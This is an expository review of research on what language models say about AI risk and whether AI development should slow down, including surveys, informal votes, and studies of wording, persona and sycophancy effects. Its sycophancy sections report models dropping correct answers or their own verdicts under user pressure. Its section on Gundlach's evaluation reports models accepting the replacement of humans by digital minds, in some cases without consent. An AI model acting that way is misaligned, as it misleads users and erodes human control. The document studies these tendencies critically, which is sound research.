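Even a reliable survey needs sensible answer options, and the obvious choice is a single scale from "faster" to "slower". In August 2025, Denkenberger made a 21-step scale for a poll on a forum for effective altruists, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. Step 1 is to subsidise superintelligence everywhere without regulation, step 7 is neutral, and step 21 is never to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. Of 39 votes, 13 percent were for never building it, 26 percent for some kind of pause now, and 5 percent for acceleration. Denkenberger warned that the order probably wouldn't make sense to everyone and that voters might have to average across steps.

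The steps differ in more than speed. Some are about who should build AI, such as a safer American laboratory. Others involve a pause after a specific event, such as a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, or a ban on something specific, such as AI agents. One voter chose "neutral" for now but wanted liability rules once AI agents improved. Another voted for moderate regulation, then noticed several conditional pauses further along the line that also seemed reasonable. A third would have accepted anything from about step 9 to step 15.

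*Poll on De/Accelerating AI* put the same 21 positions to about 30 people in the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism, but let them vote on each position separately. Support did not rise and fall smoothly along the line:

| Step | Position | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pause if AI is greatly accelerating AI progress | Strong |
| 13 | Ban AI agents | Near zero |
| 14 | Pause if AI causes a major disaster | Strong |
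| 16 | Make AI progress very slow through heavy regulation | Strong |
| 17 | Pause if there is mass unemployment | Near zero |
| 18 | Pause now if every country does | Strongest |
| 19 | Pause now in one country alone | Near zero |
| 20 | Shut AI down for decades | Moderate |
| 21 | Never build artificial general intelligence | Strong opposition |

Both polls are tiny and drew on unusual communities, so they are weak evidence of public opinion. They do show a problem with asking a model to choose a number from 1 to 21. If half of its runs gave 16 and the other half 18, the average would be 17, a pause triggered by mass unemployment, which the model never chose. Asking about each position separately avoids this error but produces 21 answers rather than a single score.

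## What models say about the speed and risk of AI

Researchers have measured current models' answers about the danger of AI much better than their answers about its pace. One survey covers 241 models' estimates of existential risk. Models' answers on whether AI should slow down come only from a newspaper's questions to three models, an exploratory evaluation that cost less than $20 to run, and some informal votes. Nobody seems to have published a test of how a large set of models responds to each position in a list like Denkenberger's 21 positions on speed.

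### A narrow band around 10 percent

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked models for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. It has no end date, so the answers aren't comparable with estimates of extinction by 2100. Each model also had to give a 90 percent interval (a range that it was 90 percent confident contained the probability), pick one of four causes, and justify its answer in at most 150 words.

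Kauk reached the models through OpenRouter, a platform that offers access to many developers' models. The final sample had 241 models from 33 developers, after Kauk removed duplicates, specialised systems for coding, role play or image generation, and a few models with missing data. Seventeen of the developers are American and 13 are Chinese. The oldest model dates from May 2023, but about half came out after early March 2026. On 6 November 2026, Kauk queried each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, with no system prompt and no web access. This cost about $35 in total.

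The table compares the models at their default settings with the researchers who answered the same question.

| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90 percent of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (a measure of spread) | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models look more pessimistic than the researchers if we compare medians, since the median model gave twice the figure of the median researcher. But the researchers' mean is well above the models', because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. The researchers answered in 2023, and AI has changed so much since then that their views may have changed too, so the table can't show whether models are now more or less pessimistic than experts.

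The difference in spread is harder to explain away. Each model's figure is the mean of five runs, which reduces chance variation, whereas each researcher answered once. According to Kauk's reliability figures, differences between models and settings account for about 54 percent of the variation in single answers, and chance for the rest. With one answer per model, the standard deviation would therefore be roughly 5.8 points instead of 4.6, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

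The 241 models are not independent respondents, however, because the average developer has seven models in the sample and different developers train on much of the same text. About 18 percent of the explanations mention surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may be something like an average of what people have written. If so, they don't simply repeat the 2023 survey, whose median is half as high.

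Models resemble one another on other subjects too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) found that eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, varied less than people do in their basic beliefs about the world. None of the questions concerned the speed of technological development.

Older models gave widely different answers to a related forecasting question. Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024) asked 16 models how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was to emerge by 2030. The answers ranged from 3 percent for Reka-Core to 47.6 percent for GPT-4o, with a median of 12.5 percent. People define AGI differently, so the contrast with Kauk's narrow band could come from the question as well as from the age of the models. Timing forecasts also matter for views on speed, because a respondent who expects AGI in 2060 has less reason to want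 an urgent slowdown than one who expects it in 2030, even if both put the eventual risk at 10 percent.

### Loss of control as the expected cause

Kauk offered four possible causes: loss of control over AI, a competitive race, organisational failures and malicious use. The models chose loss of control in 88 percent of answers, the race in 10 percent, organisational failures in 1 percent, and malicious use almost never. At their default settings, 221 of the 241 models chose loss of control in most of their runs. Kauk shuffled the options for each query, so their order can't explain the result.

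The way the question was set up might explain part of this result. The outcome includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which is close to what losing control over AI means. A terrorist's engineered virus would lead to that outcome through a longer chain of events. The models also had to choose a single cause, although the prompt noted that the causes interact. One cause, the race, directly concerns haste, because it covers companies and armies that deploy unsafe AI for fear of falling behind. A model that explained the outcome as companies racing and therefore losing control would still have had to pick one of the two causes. The 10 percent for the race is therefore a poor measure of how often models connect danger with speed.

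### Which models give higher estimates

Kauk fitted a statistical model to separate the influence of price, release date, region and other characteristics. If μ is the risk estimate expected from a given model at a given reasoning setting, then

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = **β** · **x** + *u* + *v*

where **x** lists the model's characteristics, **β** holds the effect of each one, *u* is an adjustment for the developer and *v* is an adjustment for the individual model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each characteristic therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, called an odds ratio.

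More expensive models gave higher estimates. A tenfold higher price multiplied the odds by 1.29, which would turn an estimate of 10 percent into about 12.5 percent. For an otherwise typical model, the fitted estimate rises from 7.0 percent at 3 cents per million input tokens to 13.2 percent at $16. Capability may explain the pattern, since expensive models tend to be more capable. But Kauk had no direct measure of capability, and companies also set prices for commercial reasons.

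Newer models did not give clearly higher estimates. The odds ratio for each later year was 1.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.22, which is compatible with no change. Their estimates were closer together, though, at around 10 percent. The standard deviation fell from 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 to 3.4 among those released from that date on. Newer models also expressed more doubt about their estimates, giving higher upper limits for their intervals.

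Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones. The odds ratio was 1.25, which would raise an estimate of 10 percent to about 12 percent. But its confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 1.52, and a joint test of all three regions was not significant at the usual threshold. The difference in the upper limits of the intervals was clearer. These results don't show that Chinese models favour more restraint.

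Reasoning for longer had little effect on the best estimate, but it raised the upper limit of the interval. Compared with medium reasoning, maximum reasoning raised that limit by 2.7 percentage points on average, and switching reasoning off lowered it by 1.5. The setting therefore matters mainly to people who plan for the bad end of the range, as defenders of precaution recommend.

All of these results come from one English prompt, sent through one platform with default sampling settings. They give an unusually precise picture of the models' answers under those conditions, but they can't show how consistently the models would answer 10 percent under different ones.

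### Favourable answers about general AI

In *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues*, Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025) asked seven models 39 questions about the possible benefits and risks of AGI. Topics included excitement, trust, safety, jobs, inequality, medicine and misuse. Each question had five possible answers, scored from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

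The models averaged 3.77, with GPT-4 scoring highest at 4.12 and Google's Bard lowest at 3.32. The 337 people who took the survey averaged 2.97, almost at the midpoint. Most of them belonged to two university networks in Serbia, so they don't represent people in general well. But a third group, from an international community of futurists, averaged 3.09, which was also less favourable than Bard's score.

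The tests ran between 29 December 2023 and 1 January 2024, and all the models are now obsolete. Readers could miss this because the journal version appeared only in April 2026, as Bojić recounts in *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* (2026). The published scores don't support a student's observation, also reported there, that commercial models seemed more favourable to AGI than open ones. The three open models average 3.86 and the four commercial ones 3.69. A more favourable view among commercial models would be interesting if companies that hope to build AGI also shape what their models answer about it. Bojić adds that the study did not demonstrate deliberate manipulation by anyone.

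A respondent with Amodei's views and one with Andreessen's could both score well above 3 on the 39 questions, so a favourable attitude to AGI does not imply a particular view about how fast it should be developed.

### Three answers to a newspaper

In *챗GPT·클로드·제미나이에 물었다..."AI 개발 늦춰야 할까?"* ("We asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini: should AI development slow down?"), the journalist 안 (2026) asked the models about speed directly. The article appeared on the Korean news site iNews24 on 17 September 2026, five days after the heads of four laboratories endorsed a slower pace. 안 instructed each model to give its own judgement, the same one it would give to any account, and not to adapt its answer to a user's views or earlier conversations.

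All three models answered that the means of verifying and controlling AI are falling behind its capabilities. They recommended different responses.

| Model | Answer | What it would slow | Reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | A conditional slowdown | The development or release of a frontier model whose abilities clearly exceed people's capacity to evaluate, monitor and control it | AI research as a whole need not slow down |
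| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | In favour of a slowdown | The growth of frontier capabilities | It needs independent verification and wide participation, because a partial slowdown could fail or backfire |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Differential acceleration | The careless release of very large autonomous systems that nobody has shown to be safe | A general slowdown is impractical and gives up too much, and safety research should speed up |

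GPT-5.6 Sol said a developer should postpone further scaling or wide release if a model can't reliably block dangerous behaviour or if independent evaluations leave a lot of uncertainty. Claude Opus 5 put more weight on outside checks and said people should not rely on an AI system's own assurance that it is safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro said the problem is the imbalance between capability and control, not speed itself, and recommended improving control rather than reducing capability.

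The article is limited evidence because it presents only one answer from each model. An instruction to ignore the user can't remove the influence of training, a limit stated in the answers from both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. 안 doesn't report whether the models could search the web. A search that week would have returned plenty of coverage of the call for a slowdown, such as *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). All three companies have since released newer models, which may answer differently.

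### Votes on a pause

Other informal tests gave the models fixed options. In one, IBTimes UK reports, Gemini and ChatGPT both declined, for different reasons, to sign a call to prohibit superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, issued in late 2025. Their refusals are weak evidence that they oppose a ban, because developers may train models not to endorse any political cause.

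The AI vendor Opper runs a site where several models vote on a question and discuss it. In one vote, according to Opper, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all opposed a pause in AI development. Their answers gave the familiar arguments that nobody could enforce a pause, that it would leave AI development to irresponsible actors and authoritarian states, and that it would delay advances in medicine and climate science.

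Another vote, Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, had five options: a ten-year pause, a permanent stop, racing to superintelligence within a few years, racing while holding a rival back and slowing down afterwards, and racing with a moderate slowdown that uses up part of the lead. All six models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6, chose the last. This result fits the vote against a pause, but it could also mean that models tend to choose the compromise on any list. The question mentioned the "huge upsides" of superintelligence, and the models could read and respond to one another's votes, so the six votes are weaker evidence than six separate answers would be.

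In a third, less one-sided vote, Opper had 46 models imagine being an early AGI that has calculated a 1 percent chance of disaster. Twenty-eight, including Claude Opus 4.7, voted to continue AI development, while a small Gemini model voted to stop permanently. Models can therefore disagree about speed even when given the same estimate of risk, though playing a role may have affected their votes.

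### Pausing at the price of growth

In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models questions to try to find out what they would give up. Some involve decisions about running a frontier AI laboratory or spending philanthropic money. The questions cover whether to race towards AGI or pause, how to weigh extinction risk against the loss of human control, and how far minds that run on computers should spread. Gundlach wrote some of the questions, using OpenAI's model Astra to refine the wording, and adapted the rest from the set *Hard Cases for AI Behavioural Design*.

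Some models recommended pausing AI development even when economic growth was extremely high. This is more informative than general support for caution, because growth is central to Andreessen's case for speed and these models ranked something else above it. The finding covers only some models, so it doesn't establish a typical view. A respondent can also support a pause for everyone but oppose punishing those who continue, and the models disagreed sharply about how to enforce one. Much of the human dispute is about enforcement too.

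On many other questions, models from different companies gave surprisingly similar answers. They tended to accept people handing decisions to AI if this improved welfare enough, though the required gain varied. They were relatively comfortable with futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, in some cases even without the humans' consent. They generally rejected bargains with rogue AIs and preferred several centres of power to a single dominant actor.

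Models' readiness to hand over decisions makes Kauk's 10 percent harder to interpret. Kauk's question groups extinction with permanent disempowerment, and most people would consider both disasters. If a model's answers treat some transfers of power to AI as acceptable, part of its 10 percent may be the probability of an outcome that it would not rate as very bad. Asking about the two outcomes separately would settle this.

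Gundlach calls the evaluation preliminary. It took about two weeks, and language models wrote all the code. Astra refined the questions, and its wording may have biased the answers of similar models. Gundlach plans to add more realistic scenarios and to test how robust the answers are. For now, the evaluation is better evidence that models can disagree about a pause than of how many favour one.

### Which answers take a side

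Some of the models' answers are compatible with almost any view about speed. The next table compares their answers with positions people have taken in the dispute.

| Answer | Models that gave it | People who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research should speed up | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Almost nobody |
| Verification and control lag behind capability | All three in the newspaper test | Few, apart from those who think the dangers small |
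| Slow a frontier model if its abilities clearly exceed human control | GPT-5.6 Sol | Few, as long as nobody says how to tell |
| Slow frontier AI, with wide participation and verification | Claude Opus 5 | Andreessen and Huang |
| A general slowdown gives up too much | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scher and colleagues, who would accept the loss |
| Pause AI even when growth is very high | Some models in Gundlach's evaluation | Andreessen, and also Amodei, who rejects a pause |

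GPT-5.6 Sol's answer is the hardest to classify because it made slowing down conditional, and even Zuckerberg could accept the same condition. He opposed a coordinated slowdown but still wanted each laboratory to set a safe pace. What the answer recommends now depends on whether current models meet the condition. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to saying they do, since it was one of three models that described control as lagging behind capability, but it kept its recommendation conditional. A follow-up question about whether the time to slow down had already come would have been more informative than the original question.

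Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer opposes a general slowdown more clearly than its talk of balance suggests. The slowdown it accepted applies only to releasing systems. Scher and colleagues want to restrict training, and Amodei wants companies to wait before using a new model to improve the next, but a company could follow Gemini 3.1 Pro's advice without doing either. The model also opposed a pause in the Opper vote, arguing that a pause would give way to irresponsible actors.

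Claude Opus 5 favoured restraint most of the three, but it had reservations about partial slowdowns. It is unclear from its answer whether a delay by one company, such as Anthropic's later six-week training delay, would be worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.6 had voted against a pause for fear of who would carry on, and Claude Opus 5 accepted this as a serious objection. The two answers may therefore reflect the same position, that restraint is worthwhile only if rivals join.

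Three answers are too few to show whether models follow their developers' positions or whether Anthropic's model is the most cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro advised against a general slowdown a few days after Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed a slower pace, so at least one answer differed from the view of the developer's leadership. Gundlach's evaluation suggests that developers' models differ in another way, with Anthropic's standing out most on questions about human authority. But a model can call for human control over AI without calling for AI to be delayed. Kauk's survey doesn't show whether developers' models differ on delay, because it groups developers only by region and asks only about risk.

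## How wording, role and pressure change the answers

Neither the Korean newspaper nor Kauk varied the wording of the question, so their results can't show framing effects, which are changes in the answer caused by wording, order or context rather than the substance of the question. Researchers have measured these effects on moral dilemmas, gambles and political statements, but apparently not on the pace of technology. Any estimate of their size for a question such as "Should AI slow down?" is therefore an inference from those other subjects.

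### Option order and the pull of "yes" and "no"

Suppose a model must either accept or reject a pause on large training runs. It answers "no" to "Do you approve of the pause?" and "no" to "Do you oppose the pause?" These answers contradict each other. The model may be biased towards the word "no" or towards whichever option comes second. A researcher who asked only one question would see what looks like a clear opinion.

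*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these explanations using 20 moral dilemmas and about 1.35 million answers from ten recent models. Its measure is the share of answers that endorse an action when "yes" means endorsing it, minus the share when "no" means endorsing it. A model that holds the same view under both wordings scores 0, and a model that always answers "no" scores −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off scored −0.91. By swapping the order in which "yes" and "no" were printed, Huang attributed −0.70 of this score to the word and −0.21 to its position.

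GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08 on the same test, but that test did not reveal the model's tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and varied which letter meant what, this tendency measured 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Claude Opus 5 was nearly free of such effects at its maximum reasoning setting, but with reasoning off, word, position and label all affected its answers.

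People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, an effect survey researchers put at around 10 percent. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, used legal texts to test five older models for the same tendency and concluded that in English they lean towards answering "no", whether that answer means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

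Braun's English counts can also be read another way, because the models seem to have been rejecting the statement put to them rather than favouring the word "no". GPT-4o chose the first of two labels, such as "valid" over "void", 63 percent of the time. Asked whether the first label was right, it said "yes" only 37 percent of the time. Asked whether it disagreed with the first label, it said "no", thereby accepting it, 43 percent of the time. If GPT-4o favoured the word "no", that last figure should have been above 63 percent. Acceptance fell instead, as it did for the other four models. On an agreement scale, a model that rejects statements in this way would reject both "Slowing AI down would do more harm than good" and "AI companies should slow down", so it would look cautious on the first and accelerationist on the second.

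Newer models can be almost immune to layout when a question has an answer they can calculate. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens or a sure payment of between 5 and 15, and estimated the sure payment that each model valued as highly as the gamble. Reversing the order of the options changed this figure by nothing at all for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. For Claude Opus 5 it changed by 0.95 tokens. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures, where a higher number means more movement, show the reverse.)

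According to Mikaelson and colleagues, recent models are more stable because they tend to calculate that the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average and choose accordingly. The question "Should AI slow down?" has no agreed numbers for such a calculation, so there is little reason to expect the same stability.

### Forced and free answers

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), from early that year, is the best-known warning about opinion surveys of models. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. When the prompt didn't force a choice, four models never picked an option, and even the most compliant failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. Earlier researchers had avoided this by forcing a choice. Röttger and colleagues tried several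 ways of doing so, including the plea "or I will lose my job", and which ones worked varied widely between models.

They then tested the two most compliant models, GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model, more closely. Minor changes, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "thoughts", produced contradictory answers on 23 statements for GPT-3.5 and 14 for Mistral. When the models wrote blog posts or opinion pieces, about one statement in three went from mostly "agree" on the form to mostly "disagree" in the writing, and none went the other way. A one-way shift can't be random noise, so the form must have pulled the models towards agreement, or the writing task towards disagreement.

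Both models still stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the political map under all ten phrasings of the multiple-choice question. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. If that holds for views on technology, a survey could establish that a model leans towards restraint without reliably measuring how far.

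Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reported more reassuring results in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to models including GPT-4o and Llama 3. They compared answers across paraphrases of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They scored the inconsistency of each set of answers as the average distance from the distribution that best represents them all. The score is 0 if the answers are identical and about 0.46 if the model switches completely between two options.

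Large models were fairly consistent on all four comparisons. Across related questions, Llama 3 had an average inconsistency score of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for a group of 84 people (lower scores mean more consistent answers). But consistency fell on controversial topics. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only 17 percent more consistent. The version of Llama 3 without post-training averaged 0.12 and was about equally consistent on every topic.

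The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Röttger and colleagues drew their most striking results from a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-3.5, while Moore and colleagues focused on models with at least 34 billion parameters and included many questions that hardly anyone disputes. A pause in AI development is presumably a disputed topic, more like euthanasia than women's rights. All these models are now obsolete, so the papers are more useful for their methods than for describing current assistants.

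Free text seems to be the better way to question current models. Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words, without listed options, and used a second model to record which course each one chose. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers they both scored. The recorded decisions also closely matched the tested models' ratings on numerical scales, with a median correlation of 0.87.

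### Gains and losses

People tend to choose a programme that is certain to save 200 of 600 people over a gamble on saving everyone, but they tend to prefer the gamble when the same programme is described as certain to let 400 die. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested models for this effect using a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The models chose the certain option less often when the options were described in terms of losses. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

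More information usually narrowed the gap. When the models could first read up to four cards about factors such as costs, timing and reliability, the gap fell from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 and from 41 to 6 for GPT-4o, but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. But the cards mostly gave reasons to prefer the certain option, so part of the improvement may come from models choosing that option under either wording.

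These were mostly older models, and all six answered without reasoning first. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found that wording outcomes as gains or losses hardly changed the answers of models trained to reason, but strongly changed those of conversational models. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused this difference. This fits the finding about expected value, since a model that calculates the same expected value from both descriptions should answer both the same way.

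Advice seems to change more easily than bets do. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models answered high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as either a chance of gain or a chance of loss. The recommendation changed category in 32 percent of 6,644 matched sets, but few of these changes were reversals between "yes" and "no". In 1,301 sets the answer went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and in 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain".

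Counting choices can also miss an effect of wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which took the certain option in 485 of 500 answers even under the loss wording. But it assigned the risky option a probability about 34 points higher under that wording than under the gain wording.

Both sides of the dispute over speed emphasize losses. Andreessen points to lives that would be lost if AI slowed down, and Scher and colleagues to lives that faster AI would put at risk. Kauk's question also named only the bad outcome. A simple check would be to ask the same models for the probability that humanity avoids extinction and keeps control, since the two probabilities should add up to 100 percent.

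### The task, the role and the language

A model's answer can also change with the writing task it is given. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices, first with no stated task and then while reasoning towards a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. One experiment compared 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. Changing the task significantly changed the choices in 37 percent of the comparisons between tasks. For one large Llama model, the figure was also 37 percent, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing and 5 percent for changing the temperature.

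The second experiment used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to place 50 outcomes on a scale of preference. The broad order was similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another varied with the task. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, and in none when it was a news article.

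This matters for Gundlach's finding that some models would pause AI even if it meant giving up very high growth, because the amount of growth a model would give up for safety is the same kind of trade-off rate. A model might accept that loss in a bare prompt and refuse it in a newspaper column. Trhlik and colleagues also found that the bare prompt was often an outlier, so researchers can't assume that removing the context reveals the model's real view. The experiment doesn't rule out that a model writing for Reddit is only giving Reddit's readers what they expect, but people who read the post get the same opinion either way.

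An assigned role goes further, because it tells the model who to be. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested whether giving models a persona in the system prompt made them less likely to echo the user. The personas mainly changed the models' starting positions. A model told to act as a venture fund's analyst would probably start out more in favor of acceleration.

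Language is the least understood of these influences. The large models that Moore and colleagues tested gave fairly similar answers in four languages, but the patterns Braun found in English did not carry over to German or Polish. Translation can also change the question. The Korean verb in the newspaper's headline, 늦추다, can mean either "slow down" or "postpone", which English speakers may hear as different policies. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 11 paraphrases of every statement in each of 14 languages. That design would let researchers check whether answers differ more between languages than between two wordings in the same language.

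### What the user thinks

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. A user can trigger it by stating an opinion, or just an identity from which the model guesses their opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* varied opinion and identity separately on political policy questions and concluded that a model's stance is not a fixed trait. Stating a job should have a similar effect to stating an identity, though a less predictable one. "I am a machine-learning engineer" doesn't reveal the user's view the way "I campaign for a pause" does, because engineers disagree about how fast technology should advance.

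The answers often become vaguer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had seven models judge people's posts as outside observers and then reply to the people who wrote them. The replies were more agreeable or more non-committal than the judgements. A model that judged an argument for a pause to be half right might therefore tell the writer that it raises important questions.

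Users also argue back. In a 2023 experiment, described in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), merely asking "are you sure?" reversed 46 percent of answers, averaged over ten models of the time. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, made a more careful test of eleven recent models. They took a model's answer to one of 240 moral vignettes, added one line from the user, and asked for the verdict again. They also repeated the exchange without the line, because models sometimes change their answers unprompted. The effect of a line is

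share of answers that flip with the line − share that flip without it

averaged over all vignettes. The table gives this effect in percentage points for a user who is fairly confident of the opposite verdict, and for one who mildly questions the answer without taking a side.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
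| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, how readily a model gave way to a user's opinion was almost unrelated to how readily it gave way to a user's question, so a single sycophancy score for each model would mislead. Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers under either kind of pressure, but its answers changed more than any other model's when Mikaelson and colleagues changed the layout of a gamble. Resistance to pressure from users seems to be a separate trait from resistance to changes in layout.

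A user's opposing opinion had about 40 points more effect when at least 4 of a model's 21 initial answers to a vignette differed from the majority than when all 21 agreed. On ten such split vignettes, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the user's view almost every time. But it sometimes switched even when its initial answers were unanimous. It judged 21 times out of 21 that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, then changed its verdict to "wrong" after one sentence from the user. A user's opinion should matter most on questions where a model's first answers are already split, as they may well be on a pause.

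Changing an answer under pressure is sometimes right. Huang and Zhang repeated the test with arithmetic, where they could check the results. When challenged, Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and corrected its mistakes, while Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. Answers about the speed of AI can't be checked this way, so a model that changes its answer may have been persuaded or may have just given in. One way to tell the difference would be to compare its responses to a bare "I disagree" and to a real argument. A model that responds to reasons should shift more in response to the argument, whichever side the argument supports.

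Most of this work uses a single reply from the user. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) studies longer disputes with a benchmark of debates that have no correct answer. It counts how many turns pass before a model first changes its stance and how often the model changes it afterwards. The second count matters because a model that moves from "pause" to "don't pause" and back again has not been persuaded.

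### People's answers move too

A common reply to these findings is that human answers also depend on wording, and the evidence partly supports this. The large models that Moore and colleagues tested were at least as consistent as the human participants. Ge and colleagues gave 360 people the same bets as their models. The people reacted less to gain and loss wording than the conversational models did, and their reactions were closer to those of the reasoning models. Chandramouli and Gernand found a 19-point difference among students who had read little or nothing about the options, against 27 to 79 points for models with no cards. This comparison is rough because the students always saw the gain wording first and on different topics. Röttger and colleagues call models' instability "clearly much more extreme" than people's, but they did not test any people.

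People's answers are unstable too, and some models are steadier than people. But one answer still isn't enough to infer a belief. When a synonym changes a person's answer to a poll, pollsters conclude that the person has no firm opinion on the matter, and we could conclude the same about a model. The corrections developed for people also don't automatically apply to models, because people tend to agree, while the models Braun tested tended to disagree.

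The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides human answers on AI policy to compare with the models' answers. The institute campaigns for AI regulation but describes its research as independent. In June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between two policies at a time.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
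| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would last only until research proved such systems safe. The rows don't conflict, because a voter who ranks standards first, a ban second and no regulation last would give all three majority answers. But a campaigner could quote the last row to show that 63 percent of voters want a ban, and an opponent could quote the second to show that only 21 percent do.

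We can use the scale that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to models' choices to check how well the rows agree. Excluding unsure voters, 76 percent preferred standards to a ban and 79 percent preferred a ban to no regulation. Assuming equal variances, the scale predicts that 93 percent would prefer standards to no regulation. The actual figure was 91 percent, so as a group the voters behaved almost as if they were using one scale.

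The poll is therefore weaker evidence of framing effects in people than it first appears, because changing the alternative changes the question. This also applies to its most striking result, a fall in support for banning local data centres from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative came with safety rules. The institute also reports that support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight framings, and acknowledges in its web summary that the size of the majority depends on the question. But the eight questions mostly describe different measures, from national-security testing to mandatory standards, so the range reflects both the wording and the popularity of each measure. Studies of models should record which alternative was offered, because a model that chooses a pause over doing nothing might still prefer almost any milder rule to a pause.

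### A proposed experiment

A test that keeps the policy fixed and changes only its name would show whether a model has a view on speed or is repeating the question's wording. The following design is only a proposal.

Each prompt describes a rule that a company with a finished new AI model must wait 90 days before releasing it, while independent testers examine it. The rule is called "the pause rule", "the pacing rule", "the delay rule" or "the safety-first rule". A second set of prompts replaces the AI model with an engineered microbe and changes nothing else. In half the prompts, the question is whether the government should adopt the rule, and in the other half, whether it should reject it. That makes 16 versions, or 32 with "yes" and "no" printed in both orders. Writing each of the 32 versions in five paraphrases and running each paraphrase ten times would produce 1,600 answers per model.

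Let *a* be the share of "yes" answers to "adopt" and *r* the share of "yes" answers to "reject". Two numbers then summarise each name:

support = (*a* + 1 − *r*) / 2

pull towards "yes" = *a* + *r* − 1

A model that says "yes" to adopting the rule 80 percent of the time and "yes" to rejecting it 20 percent of the time has 80 percent support and no pull. If it says "yes" to both 80 percent of the time, support is 50 percent and the pull is 60 points, because the model tends to agree with either proposal and doesn't favor the rule. With 200 answers for each name and technology, a gap in support between two names would have to exceed about 10 points to be unlikely to arise by chance.

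| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Support is the same under all four names, for AI and for microbes | A held view about testing before release in general |
| Support is the same under all four names, but differs between AI and microbes | A held view about AI in particular |
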